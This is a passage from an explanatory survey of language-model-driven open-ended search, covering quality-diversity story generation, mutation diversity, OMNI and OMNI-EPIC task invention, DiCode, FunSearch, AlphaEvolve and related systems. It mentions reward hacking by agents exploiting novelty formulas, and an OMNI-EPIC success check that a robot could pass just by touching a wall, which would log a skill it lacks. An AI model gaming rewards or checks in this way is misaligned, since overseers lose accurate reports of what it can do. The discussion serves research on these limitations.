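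The starting texts also affected quality in a way that the judge model's scores didn't reflect. When the search began with texts that a model had written without examples, QDAIF's QD score stayed about the same, but the average human rating fell from 3.90 to 2.23. The hand-written examples had apparently kept the search close to text that people like.

In one task, the judge's scores favoured the mutation model whose stories people rated lower. People gave stories from the 70-billion-weight model an average rating of 4.03, compared with 3.43 for the 13-billion-weight model, but the larger model's runs ended with a lower QD score. People rated only five stories from each model, so this could be due to chance.

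Bradley and colleagues also tried a cruder judge, which did even worse. It scored opinions by how close their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) were to that of the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The highest-scoring texts were near-copies of that phrase.

The archive preserves variety only along the dimensions that someone chose for its grid, and that choice can also skew the search. When the grid's cells ranged from stories with a heroic spy to stories with a heroic politician, many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected what happened between the two characters.

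### Whether repeated mutation keeps producing variety

An archive can keep varied candidates only if the mutation operator produces them. Language models have a poor record of producing variety, even without a loop. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by people and ten models, all written for the same 44 prompts from an online writing forum. In one set of comparisons, human readers were given a model's story and asked which of two others had the more similar plot, one by a different model or one by a person. They chose the other model's story 91% of the time. An automatic method gave similar results on a much larger sample. Neither negative prompting nor raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, helped much.

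Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, asked what happens when a model mutates its own output again and again. They removed selection altogether, so that every valid mutation became the next parent, and any loss of variety had to come from the mutation step. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and used a small language with about 17 words. The researchers counted how many different programs appeared in 300 steps and how many different skeletons, meaning programs with the details blanked out. For example, the program

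IF(IS_WALL(FORWARD), TURN_LEFT, MOVE_FORWARD)

has the skeleton

IF(PRED(DIR), ACTION, ACTION)

Turning right instead of left gives a new program with the same skeleton.

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite ran 150 such chains, with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. The median chain contained about 10 skeletons, and 87% contained fewer than 20. Classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143 skeletons per chain from the same starting points, so the small size of the language does not explain the model's low counts. Many of the model's chains ended up alternating between two programs.

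The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The next table gives averages over 30 chains for each of four instructions, with classical mutation for comparison.

| Instruction | Different programs | Different skeletons |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications." | 269 | 140 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured." | 44 | 16 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications." | 52 | 6 |
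| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied." | 52 | 1.7 |
| Classical mutation | about 270 | about 143 |

The three instructions with poor results all asked for small changes, whereas classical mutation can replace most of a program in one step. Step size may therefore explain part of the difference in results. But small steps could still have added up to new structures over 300 rounds, and with these instructions they mostly led back to old ones. Gurkan and colleagues also found that instructions with nearly the same meaning could have very different effects, so it is hard to predict which ones will work well.

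The choice of model also mattered. In one chain, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only six programs, all with the same skeleton, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 skeletons, more than classical mutation. Reasoning increased variety in both models tested with and without it. The ranking is uncertain because each combination of model and instruction had only one chain, and the models sometimes needed several attempts to write valid code. The experiment also measured variety in the programs' text rather than in what they did, and it used a language that models have hardly seen in training.

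*Evolution through Large Models* suggests that an archive can counteract this tendency. One of its three instructions also asked for a small change, and the search still filled most of its grid. Changing numbers could explain some of that, since a longer spring makes a taller robot. But to reach the heaviest cells from the simple square robot, the programs had to acquire loops or functions that called one another, so their structure changed too. Gurkan and colleagues recommend diversity-preserving methods such as archives but did not test them.

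### When the memory makes it worse

An archive can also reduce variety if it stores or retrieves candidates by score alone. This is the imitation cycle that Mhapsekar and colleagues found in their search for cache policies, where the prompts kept including the model's past successes. In their version of AlphaEvolve, new code became very similar to well-known policies within about seven rounds. They also found that the search beat SHiP++, an established policy, in about 60% of runs when the prompt contained only the best program so far. It never did when the prompt contained several of the best earlier programs, because the early successes resembled SHiP++ and the model kept producing variants of them.

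Raising the sampling temperature did not solve the problem. At a temperature of 1.0, only about ten of 100 generated policies worked at all, while at 0.7 more than 60 beat a strong published policy. Mhapsekar and colleagues conclude that a higher temperature varies the wording more than the mechanism.

Their own system, MOSAIC, replaces the stored programs with short notes on what worked and prompts the model for a design that differs from those already tried. When progress stalls, it also combines two parents, one of the eight best policies and whichever of the others has the most different embedding. Removing this crossover step greatly hurt performance on new workloads, as the first section described. A 2026 paper, *Heuristic Search as Language-Guided Program Optimization*, likewise reports that forcing a search to use distinct parents improved every method it was tried on. The method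 that improved most had kept elaborating a few successful heuristics.

But code that looks different may still work the same way. When Mhapsekar and colleagues chose parents by embedding, 64% of the offspring had the same combination of mechanism types as the first parent. When they chose parents by comparing mechanisms directly, the share fell to 22%, and the best policy was better in eight of ten runs.

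MOSAIC also switches between four language models, which raised its novelty score to 0.55, from 0.37–0.41 with any single model. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested the use of several models separately, using MAP-Elites to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. It kept the total number of model calls nearly equal and merged the archives of parallel searches that exchanged their best programs.

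| Mutation models | Cells filled (%) |
|---|---|
| One model, one search | 63.0 |
| One model, four parallel searches | 59.0 |
| Four different models, one search each | 80.6 |

Running the same model in parallel did not fill more cells, so the gain seems to come from the four models' different habits. Program quality is harder to compare, because the paper's table and the caption of its graph contradict each other about which group of four had the higher QD score. The experiment covers only one game. A mixture of models can also still leave gaps where all of them share the same habits, as the stories by different models did.

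## Inventing training environments: OMNI and OMNI-EPIC

The candidates in this section are tasks for training another learner, and unlike the stories and programs in the previous section, they have no use outside that training. The learner, called the agent, is a small neural network that controls a character in a game or a robot in a simulator. It starts with random moves and improves through reinforcement learning. The language model chooses or writes the agent's tasks, and its own weights stay fixed.

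Most tasks teach an agent nothing, either because they are too hard for it to ever earn a reward or because it has already mastered them. A program can find the tasks in between by tracking where the agent's success rate is changing. But a task of the right difficulty can still be pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware into slightly new patterns. Each pattern is learnable and there is no end to them, so the agent never learns anything else.

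Earlier researchers tried to steer agents away from such tasks with formulas for novelty or curiosity, but these formulas are prone to reward hacking. An agent rewarded for any outcome that differs from previous ones can keep earning rewards with trivial solutions that differ only on the surface. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a language model, reasoning that its training text contains a great deal of what people have written about things they find interesting or boring. The program prompts this "model of interestingness" to judge whether a task is worthwhile and different enough from what the agent can already do.

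### How OMNI measures learning progress

OMNI still tracks changes in the success rate, and uses the language model as an extra filter. The program tests the agent on every task at regular intervals and makes four calculations for each one:

1. s = (e − r) / (1 − r)
2. p ← 0.1s + 0.9p
3. q ← 0.1p + 0.9q
4. learning progress = |f(p) − f(q)|, where f(x) = 0.9x / (0.8x + 0.1)

e is the agent's success rate in the test and r is the success rate of random moves, so s is 0 for an agent that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The running average p follows s, and q follows p with a further delay. A gap between p and q means the success rate has changed recently.

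Suppose random moves never complete a task, and the agent has always failed it too but now succeeds in half its attempts. Then p rises to 0.05 and q to 0.005, which gives a learning progress of 0.28. If the agent's success rate stays there, both averages approach 0.5 and learning progress eventually returns to zero, even though the agent still fails half the time.

The function f magnifies changes at low success rates. A gap between 0% and 10% counts as 0.5, while one between 90% and 100% counts as 0.012. The program gives tasks with more learning progress a larger sampling weight, so the agent practises them more often. The last step of the calculation takes an absolute value, so learning progress is also high when the agent is getting worse at a task. The agent therefore returns to skills it is forgetting.

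### Filtering out the boring tasks

The main experiment used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools, often needing one tool to make the next. Zhang and colleagues counted 15 tasks from the game as interesting, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks that only repeat the originals, such as "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood", and 1,023 dummy tasks that the agent always fails.

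To sort the tasks, the program first labels the one with the highest success rate, say "collect wood", as interesting. It then prompts GPT-3 to answer True or False on whether each remaining task is interesting, given that the player can do the first task well and wants to learn as many different skills as possible. GPT-3 should reject "collect 2 wood" and the other repeats. The program then labels the most successful task still on the list, perhaps "place table", as interesting and prompts GPT-3 again, repeating this until every task has a label. Finally, it multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

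If we ignore the dummy tasks and assume that the other 105 all have equal learning progress, boring tasks take up 90/105 of the agent's practice without the filter, or 86%. With the filter, their combined weight is 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, compared with 15 for the interesting tasks, so their share falls to 0.09/15.09, or 0.6%. Each interesting task then gets about seven times as much practice.

The next table gives medians over ten runs of 100 million steps each. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time.

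| How the program picks tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned (of 105) | Average success, interesting tasks (%) | Average success, all tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 | 52 | 42 |
| By learning progress, with the filter | 14 | 82 | 78 | 56 |

With the filter, the agent also learned more of the boring tasks, even though it hardly ever practised them. Presumably an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect a second piece.

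The methods ranked similarly in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions. Its 1,364 tasks were sequences of up to five instructions, such as going to an object and then opening a door. The agent learned eight tasks with learning progress and a GPT-4 filter, four with learning progress alone and one with random selection. Average success was much lower than before, below 1% for every method, because most of the sequences were too hard for any of the agents.

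These results are good evidence that filtering helps, but weaker evidence that a language model has a general sense of what people find interesting. The GPT-3 prompt included three worked examples, each of which marked a task as False if it repeated one the player could already do, and the researchers had used the same rule to define boring tasks. The BabyAI prompt also included examples in which recombining known instructions was boring. In both games, a hand-written list of the interesting tasks worked about as well as the language model. Using the model removes the need to write such a list, which matters more when there are too many tasks to go through by hand.

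The filter was less effective when Zhang and colleagues added reworded duplicates, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". In these shorter runs, the agent learned 66 of the 90 interesting tasks with the filter and 53 without it, but almost the same number of tasks in total (307 and 302). The filter worked better once the language model received more information about the agent.

### From choosing tasks to inventing them

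In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model only chose tasks from a list, but in a third experiment, set in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, GPT-4 had to invent them. Its prompt listed what the agent could do, what the agent had tried and failed to do, and every object in the room. In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. It also wrote each task as a sequence of conditions that a program could check. To complete the first task, the agent had to have the potato in view, then the knife, and then the potato had to be in slices.

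The agent learned 13 of these tasks, with 60% success now counting as learned. When the program generated tasks at random, the agent learned two if the program picked among them by learning progress and none if it picked randomly. The comparison is weak evidence of which agent was more capable, because each was tested only on the tasks from its own run. A randomly generated task could involve up to ten conditions in a row, so GPT-4's tasks were probably far easier. The result mainly shows that GPT-4 can suggest tasks an agent can learn.

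*Voyager* (2023), which appeared at about the same time, also used a language model to propose tasks in Minecraft. The model also played the game by writing code that called ready-made commands, so no neural network had to learn the controls. Zhang and colleagues accept that this takes less computation than reinforcement learning but object that it limits the agent to what the commands allow.

### OMNI-EPIC: writing the world as well

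GPT-4 could invent kitchen tasks, but it could not add a staircase to the kitchen. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had a language model write the code for the environment itself, including its objects, their movements and the reward. The loop has seven steps:

1. The archive starts with three task descriptions: crossing a bridge with gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal.
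2. A program picks a task from the archive at random and uses embeddings to find the most similar ones, up to five that an agent has learned and five that it has failed. Claude 3 Opus reads these with their code and describes a new task. Its prompt says that the task should be learnable and also novel, useful or surprising.
3. Claude 3 Opus turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator called PyBullet. If the code does not run, the model receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
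4. GPT-4o compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. The program discards the task if the answer is no.
5. An agent trains on the task for two million steps, starting from the network that learned the most similar completed task.
6. A success check, which the model wrote along with the environment, tests the agent. If the agent fails, a model can revise the task once, for instance by simplifying the world or changing the reward, and the agent tries again.
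7. The task enters the archive as a success or a failure, and either kind can appear in later prompts.

Unlike the archive in MAP-Elites, this one has no grid, so nobody has to decide in advance which features make tasks different, and the archive can grow without limit. GPT-4o's verdict in step 4 replaces the grid's cells in determining whether a task is different enough to keep.

The agent in these experiments was a model of the Star Wars robot R2-D2, which could go forwards or backwards, turn either way, jump or do nothing. In one run it had learned to cross the bridge with gaps, and also a bridge whose segments moved up and down. Claude 3 Opus then proposed a bridge with both features. The code placed six coloured segments, each three metres long and separated by one-metre gaps, between two platforms. Every segment rose and sank by a metre in a two-second cycle, out of step with its neighbours.

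At each moment, the agent gained a point if it was higher than the platforms' surface and lost one if it was lower. It also earned a reward proportional to its speed towards the far platform. The attempt ended if the agent fell, and succeeded if the agent came within 25 centimetres of the centre of the far platform. The agent learned this new task starting from the network that could already cross the moving bridge.

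Failures affected later proposals too. When the agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks didn't involve pushing. After it failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles.

### What the OMNI-EPIC experiments found

In that run, the agents learned 16 tasks and failed six, and GPT-4o rejected one as uninteresting. Faldor and colleagues then changed parts of the system, with one run for each change:

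| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Prompt shows random tasks from the archive, not similar ones | 5 |
| Prompt shows no failed tasks | 7 |
| Prompt asks for interesting tasks but not learnable ones | 0 |

Each result comes from a single run, so the difference between 5 and 7 means little. But a language model that aimed only for novelty and interest scored zero, producing nothing the robot could learn. When the prompt left out failed tasks, the model kept proposing tasks similar to ones the agent had already failed.

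Agents also learned more tasks when they started from an earlier network. Over five repetitions with 25 tasks each, they learned a median of 63.2% of the tasks, compared with 36.8% for agents that started from scratch with the same amount of training. Skills from one invented task therefore carry over to the next. The share of tasks learned fell as the runs went on, and the gap between the two groups widened, which suggests that the tasks were getting harder and depended more on earlier ones.

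To see how varied the tasks could become, the researchers ran 200 rounds without training any agents and assumed that every task would succeed. The tasks soon moved beyond the three starting ideas to include levers, moving goals, a dodgeball arena and waiting tables in a restaurant. Versions without the archive or without the model of interestingness filled significantly fewer cells in a grid based on task embeddings. But without real failures, nothing kept the tasks within the robot's abilities. One required the robot to carry a ball home across a stream, even though it cannot pick anything up.

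It is less clear how well the two evaluators work. The main measure of progress counted tasks that an agent had learned and that a language model rated as interesting, so it relied on the same kind of evaluator as the search. This rating also made no difference to the full system's score, since the model rated every task that the system's agents learned as interesting. Nobody asked people whether they found the tasks interesting.

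Fifty participants watched videos of the robot and judged whether it had completed its task. They agreed with the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. Faulty code may explain some of the disagreement. In one task, the robot had to push a box against a two-metre wall, climb onto the box and jump on top of the wall. The success check only tested whether the robot was touching the wall, so driving into it would count, and the reward function gave the largest bonus for the same contact. An external evaluator ran the check, but the language model had written it, a weakness described in the first section. If the robot passed by driving into the wall, the archive would list a skill that the agent didn't have, and later tasks might build on that skill.

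Faldor and colleagues trained a separate agent for each task because they lacked the computing power to train one agent on all of them. Their experiments therefore do not test whether a long series of invented tasks makes an agent more generally capable.

### Whether invented tasks help with a task fixed in advance

A convincing test would be to choose a difficult task beforehand, train one agent on invented tasks and another only on the difficult task, and compare how well they do it. OMNI's experiments in Crafter and BabyAI used a fixed set of tasks, none invented by the language model. In the kitchen experiment and in OMNI-EPIC, models invented the tasks, but the agents were not given an outside test.

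In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) ran such a test in Craftax, a larger relative of Crafter with several underground floors. Agents in this game usually improve quickly and then get stuck, because they die before reaching the situations they could learn more from. In the DiCode system, a language model writes altered versions of the game where the agent can practise those situations.

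An archive stores these levels along with the agent's latest success rate on each. To write a new level, the program first picks a parent that the agent completes at least half the time and whose existing offspring are all still too hard, with success rates below 25%. It favours parents with a high learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The score peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50%, and falls to 0.09 at 90% and to zero for a level the agent always or never completes.

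Qwen3-235B, an open model, receives a description of the parent level and the agent's results on that level and the full game. It describes a new level and then writes the code for it, which can change the world's contents, the agent's starting items, the damage monsters do and the goal. DiCode discards code that crashes instead of trying to repair it, because repairs took more computation than they were worth. It also doesn't separately check whether a level is interesting, since a level only has to help with the full game. At least 20% of the training always takes place in the full game, and the rest uses new and old levels.

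One early level gave the agent extra equipment and ready-built workstations so it could practise making iron armour. Levels derived from it removed this help and extended the goal. Later levels added more monsters, and others required the agent to reach the second underground floor. Average success on the training levels stayed near 50% throughout, so the levels became harder about as fast as the agent improved.

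The full game gives points for easy things such as eating, so an agent can score while ignoring a level's goal. The language model would then treat the level as too hard. Mitsides and colleagues therefore added a bonus for reaching the goal, normally twice the agent's average score in the full game, so that reaching the goal stays worthwhile as the agent improves.

Each agent trained for two billion steps, which for DiCode's agent included the steps it spent on invented levels. The researchers then tested the agents on 1,024 unseen worlds of the full game, with eight runs per method.

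| | DiCode | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 48.55 | 41.59 |
| Makes iron armour (% of attempts) | 47 | 15 |
| Reaches the Gnomish Mines (%) | 32 | 9 |
| Defeats a gnome warrior (%) | 15 | 0 |
| Defeats a gnome archer (%) | 11 | 0 |
| Makes a diamond sword (%) | 6 | 3 |

Among the other methods, ordinary training on the full game scored best. Three established methods that vary the terrain of the practice worlds did no better, perhaps because rearranging rocks and water doesn't help an agent that lacks armour. Every method got the same number of game steps, but DiCode needed extra computation to run a very large language model.

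Further experiments tested which parts of DiCode matter:

| Version of DiCode | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 48.55 |
| Random choice of parent level | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-weight model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-weight model | 44.38 |
| Model chooses only the goal of each level | 42.82 |
| Model sees neither the parent level nor the agent's results | 41.12 |

When the model was given neither the parent level nor the agent's results, training on the levels it invented was no better than ordinary training. This version still used a capable model that wrote playable levels, but it lacked the loop's feedback. Choosing goals alone added little, so most of the benefit came from changing the starting conditions and rules. Choosing the parent level at random lowered the average by only two points, but success against gnome warriors fell from 14.7% to 0.6%. The hardest skills apparently depend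 on building on the right earlier level.

This is good evidence that invented tasks can help with a fixed one, though it covers a single game. People also had to prepare parts of the system, including the first levels and the interface the model used to alter Craftax. Mitsides and colleagues mention EnvGen (2024) as an earlier attempt at the same thing in a simpler version of the game. In EnvGen, a language model filled in a settings file instead of writing code.

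The learnability score can favor levels where there is nothing to learn. If a level depends on luck, so that any agent succeeds half the time, its score stays at the maximum of 0.25 and the program keeps choosing it. OMNI's measure, learning progress, avoids this problem because it would settle near zero on a level where the success rate doesn't change. Mitsides and colleagues suggest combining the two measures. They think luck matters less in their own levels, where the outcome mostly depends on skill.

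### Engines and learned worlds

A generated environment can only contain what its engine supports. DiCode can alter the rules of Craftax but cannot add entirely new mechanics. PyBullet gives OMNI-EPIC more freedom but is still a single simulator with its own assumptions about physics. Faldor and colleagues propose letting the model install other simulators or write new ones. Since Python can express any computation, such a system could in principle create any environment a computer can simulate, although they expect this to require more capable models.

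*Genie* (2024) trains a neural network, called a world model, to generate playable game worlds without a hand-written engine. Faldor and colleagues point out that this work did not train agents in those worlds or adjust the difficulty to an agent's progress. World models can also hallucinate, producing events that break the rules of the world they are meant to simulate. Mitsides and colleagues chose a fixed engine to rule this out, so that whatever an agent learns in an invented level relies on mechanics that the code defines.

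## Searching for programs with a test as the evaluator

In program search, a person writes the test for success, whereas in OMNI-EPIC a language model wrote both the tasks and the tests. The test normally stays fixed, and the model writes only the programs, which a computer runs and scores. *Evolution through Large Models* used program search for its walking robots. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried it on open problems in mathematics, where a program that beats the best known score is a new result.

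### FunSearch and the cap set problem

The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with no three in a line. A set of points with no three in a line is called a cap set. Each point is a list of n numbers, all of them 0, 1 or 2, and three different points are in a line if their sum in every position is 0, 3 or 6. With n = 2 there are nine points, and (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Adding any of the other five points would complete a line. For example, (2,2) is in a line with (0,0) and (1,1), because the three add up to (3,3). No cap set in this grid has more than four points.

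Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6. For n = 8, there are 6,561 points and far too many possible collections to try, but a program can easily check a given collection and count its points. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used this check as the evaluator for a system called FunSearch.

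FunSearch evolves a program that builds a cap set, and most of that program is a fixed skeleton:

1. Give every point a priority.
2. Add the point with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line with two points already chosen.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more points fit.

Only the function that assigns the priorities evolves. At the start it gives every point the same priority. If ties go to whichever point comes first in counting order, the skeleton then picks exactly the points made up of 0s and 1s, because any point containing a 2 is blocked by two earlier points, one with 0s in place of its 2s and one with 1s. This gives a cap set of 256 in eight dimensions, and finding a larger one requires a function that puts the points in a different order.

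To find one, FunSearch keeps several separate populations of priority functions, called islands. One round goes as follows:

1. A program picks an island at random and draws two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
2. The prompt lists the worse function as "priority_v0" and the better one as "priority_v1", followed by the first line of an empty "priority_v2". The language model writes the rest.
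3. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the points in the resulting cap set.
4. If the function runs within the time and memory limits and gives a valid set, it joins the same island.

Every four hours, the program clears the half of the islands whose best functions score lowest. It restarts each of them with the best function from a surviving island, so an island that gets stuck doesn't hold up the others.

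The draw in step 1 is also designed to preserve variety. Functions with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and the chance of picking cluster i is

Pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the cluster's score and T is a temperature. A cluster that scores T more than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. T falls as the island fills up, which makes the choice greedier, and then jumps back to its starting value.

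FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. It used Codey, a fast coding model, without further training, and drew on the order of a million samples from it. Only four of 140 runs found the set.

The winning function was short enough for the researchers to read, which led to progress on a related question. The size of the largest cap set grows roughly like Cⁿ as n increases, but nobody knows C exactly. FunSearch first raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then noticed a symmetry in the program's code, restricted the search to symmetric solutions and reached 2.2202, so this second gain depended mostly on people. The upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756.

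FunSearch also evolved rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room. The evolved rules did this only when the fit was very tight and otherwise left more space, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will ever fill. On one kind of test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while the evolved rule used 0.03% more. The advantage held on problems much larger than those used in the search.

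Romera-Paredes and colleagues say the method needs three things to work well: a fast evaluator, a score that reflects partial progress, and a small part of the program that can be evolved separately from the rest. They considered theorem proving out of scope because it is unclear how to score a half-finished proof.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind relaxed some of these conditions in its next system. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare the two:

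| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time per evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many chips in parallel |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Larger models help | No | Yes |
| What the prompt contains | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their results, instructions and background material |
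| Scores | One | One or several |

The user marks the parts of the code that may change. The model then proposes edits, each pairing an exact passage from the current program with its replacement. Gemini 2.0 Flash writes most of the proposals because it is fast, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro adds occasional better ones. The archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites.

The evaluator can test programs in stages, starting with small, easy tests and running larger, harder tests only on the promising programs. The user can also supply several scores. Novikov and colleagues found that this often helped even when only one score mattered, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures work in different ways and make the prompt more varied. A language model can also grade qualities such as simplicity, so the evaluator need not be entirely external.

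AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, or grids, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The usual method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case in 7 × 7 = 49. Other methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but they could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's method can be, and the saving grows with each repetition. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, five levels of it would need about 90% as many multiplications as Strassen's method, since (48/49)⁵ ≈ 0.90.

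The language models found the 48-multiplication method indirectly, by evolving a numerical program that searches for such methods. They started from a standard program. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached them. It also rounded the numbers to whole or half values so that the final method would be exact. The winning program took 15 mutations, including changes to the optimiser, the loss function and the way the search added random noise. AlphaEvolve improved the best known count for 14 matrix sizes.

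### Effects inside Google

Some of the evolved code now runs in Google's data centres. One program helps to choose a machine for each new job. Let c be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the scheduler prefers the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs two processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with four processors and 16 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. One with four processors and 80 GB free has c = 0.5 and m = 0.1, and scores −5.8. The second has more room, but the job would leave it with plenty of memory and few processors to go with it. The rule avoids such imbalances, which can strand resources that no later job can use.

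The search used a simulator based on past workloads. Google then tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and again after putting it into service. In service, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. These tests are stronger evidence that the rule works than a high score in the search alone.

AlphaEvolve also found a better way to split up a matrix calculation used to train Gemini. This made the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the loop slightly sped up the training of the models it relies on. The work took days, whereas engineers would have needed months according to the white paper, or weeks according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025). AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, but this was less useful because Google's other design tools independently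 found the same simplification.

Computer systems suit this kind of search because researchers can score most ideas by simulating or timing them. The cache policies of Mhapsekar and colleagues, described earlier, are an example. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) predicts that as AI takes over algorithm design, systems researchers will spend more time choosing problems, suggesting starting points and interpreting solutions.

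### Removing parts of AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues tested which parts mattered by removing them one at a time on the matrix problem. One version removed evolution, so the models received the same initial program every time. Other versions left out the background material, evolved only the loss function, used only a small model, or stopped the models from improving their own instructions. Every change clearly hurt the result. Removing evolution or the background material also hurt the result on a problem about packing spheres.

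These experiments are good evidence that the archive helped Gemini 2.0 on two problems. But each average covers only three runs per target, and repeatedly sampling from one weak starting program is an easy method to beat. The experiments also don't include a simpler loop that keeps only the best program so far.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to 67 problems and included the failures. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result on most of them and beat it on several.

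They mostly used what they call search mode, in which each candidate program is given the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. One slow call to a language model can then lead to millions of quick trials. Programs that make large, rough changes tend to do best early in a run, and later ones specialise in small corrections. The result is often a chain of such programs, which may be hard to interpret even if the final construction is clear.

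In generalizer mode, a program must instead solve the problem for every size n, and its score depends on how well it does over a range of sizes. This is harder, but it can produce a formula. For finite-field Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction. A second Google system, Deep Think, proved that the construction works, and a third, AlphaProof, formalized the proof so that a computer could check it.

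The paper also compares a cheap model with one that cost about 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token. On a fairly easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but was still cheaper overall, and beating the published record cost a few dollars. On a harder problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, possibly because weaker models contribute different ideas. The four-model experiment in Core War gave a similar result.

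Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggles when the score doesn't improve in small steps, and that setting up a problem took at most a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. In both cases, the person who writes the test does a good part of the research. The two accounts are compatible because a problem with an agreed mathematical definition needs less of this work than one whose goal becomes clear only after the first results.

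### ShinkaEvolve and the number of samples

Testing thousands of samples is still slow if each one takes hours to evaluate. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) tried to use fewer in *ShinkaEvolve*, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI. It favours parents that score well and have few offspring. Before running a new program, it also compares the program's embedding with those of others on the same island. If they are too similar, a language model decides whether the new program is different enough to test.

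ShinkaEvolve draws on models from several companies and learns during the run which ones to use. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines with unknown payouts. The rule it adapts, UCB1, picks the model with the highest sum of two terms, its average reward so far and a bonus that shrinks the more often it has been used. The reward for a mutation is

reward = exp(max(r − b, 0)) − 1

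where r is the new program's score and b is the score of its parent or of the initial program, whichever is higher. An improvement of 1 earns 1.7 and an improvement of 2 earns 6.4, while a failure earns 0 however bad it is. (The system then rescales the rewards to suit the task.) The rule therefore favours a model that often fails but occasionally makes a large advance over one that makes steady small ones.

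The main test of ShinkaEvolve was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. AlphaEvolve had raised the record sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358, and ShinkaEvolve beat that within 150 program evaluations. In other experiments, it ran for 75 generations to design a procedure for solving competition mathematics and for 50 generations to improve programs for coding contests.

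The circle result shows that a good search can need few samples, but it doesn't show how much ShinkaEvolve's design contributed, because the two systems used different language models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares open-source systems more fairly, using the same configurations and budgets. CodeEvolve beat ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve on six of nine problems. It also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine, but AlphaEvolve used different models and budgets.

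### The Station

AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve follow a fixed cycle of prompt, program and score. The Station replaces this cycle with a simulated research community. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a community of typically six agents, built on different language models, that take turns to act. They choose their own research directions, run experiments, send messages, and publish papers that the others can read. These papers form the archive, and no central program decides which idea to develop next. The agents also get holidays, during which they receive random prompts to encourage new ideas.

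In August 2026 the Station's developers reported on 12 problems from AlphaEvolve's catalogue and two further case studies. The agents obtained new results on five problems:

- an infinite family of finite-field Kakeya sets
- arrangements of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping
- a record for a discretised version of the Kakeya needle problem
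- a record for the sign uncertainty problem
- a much better lower bound for Erdős's minimum overlap problem

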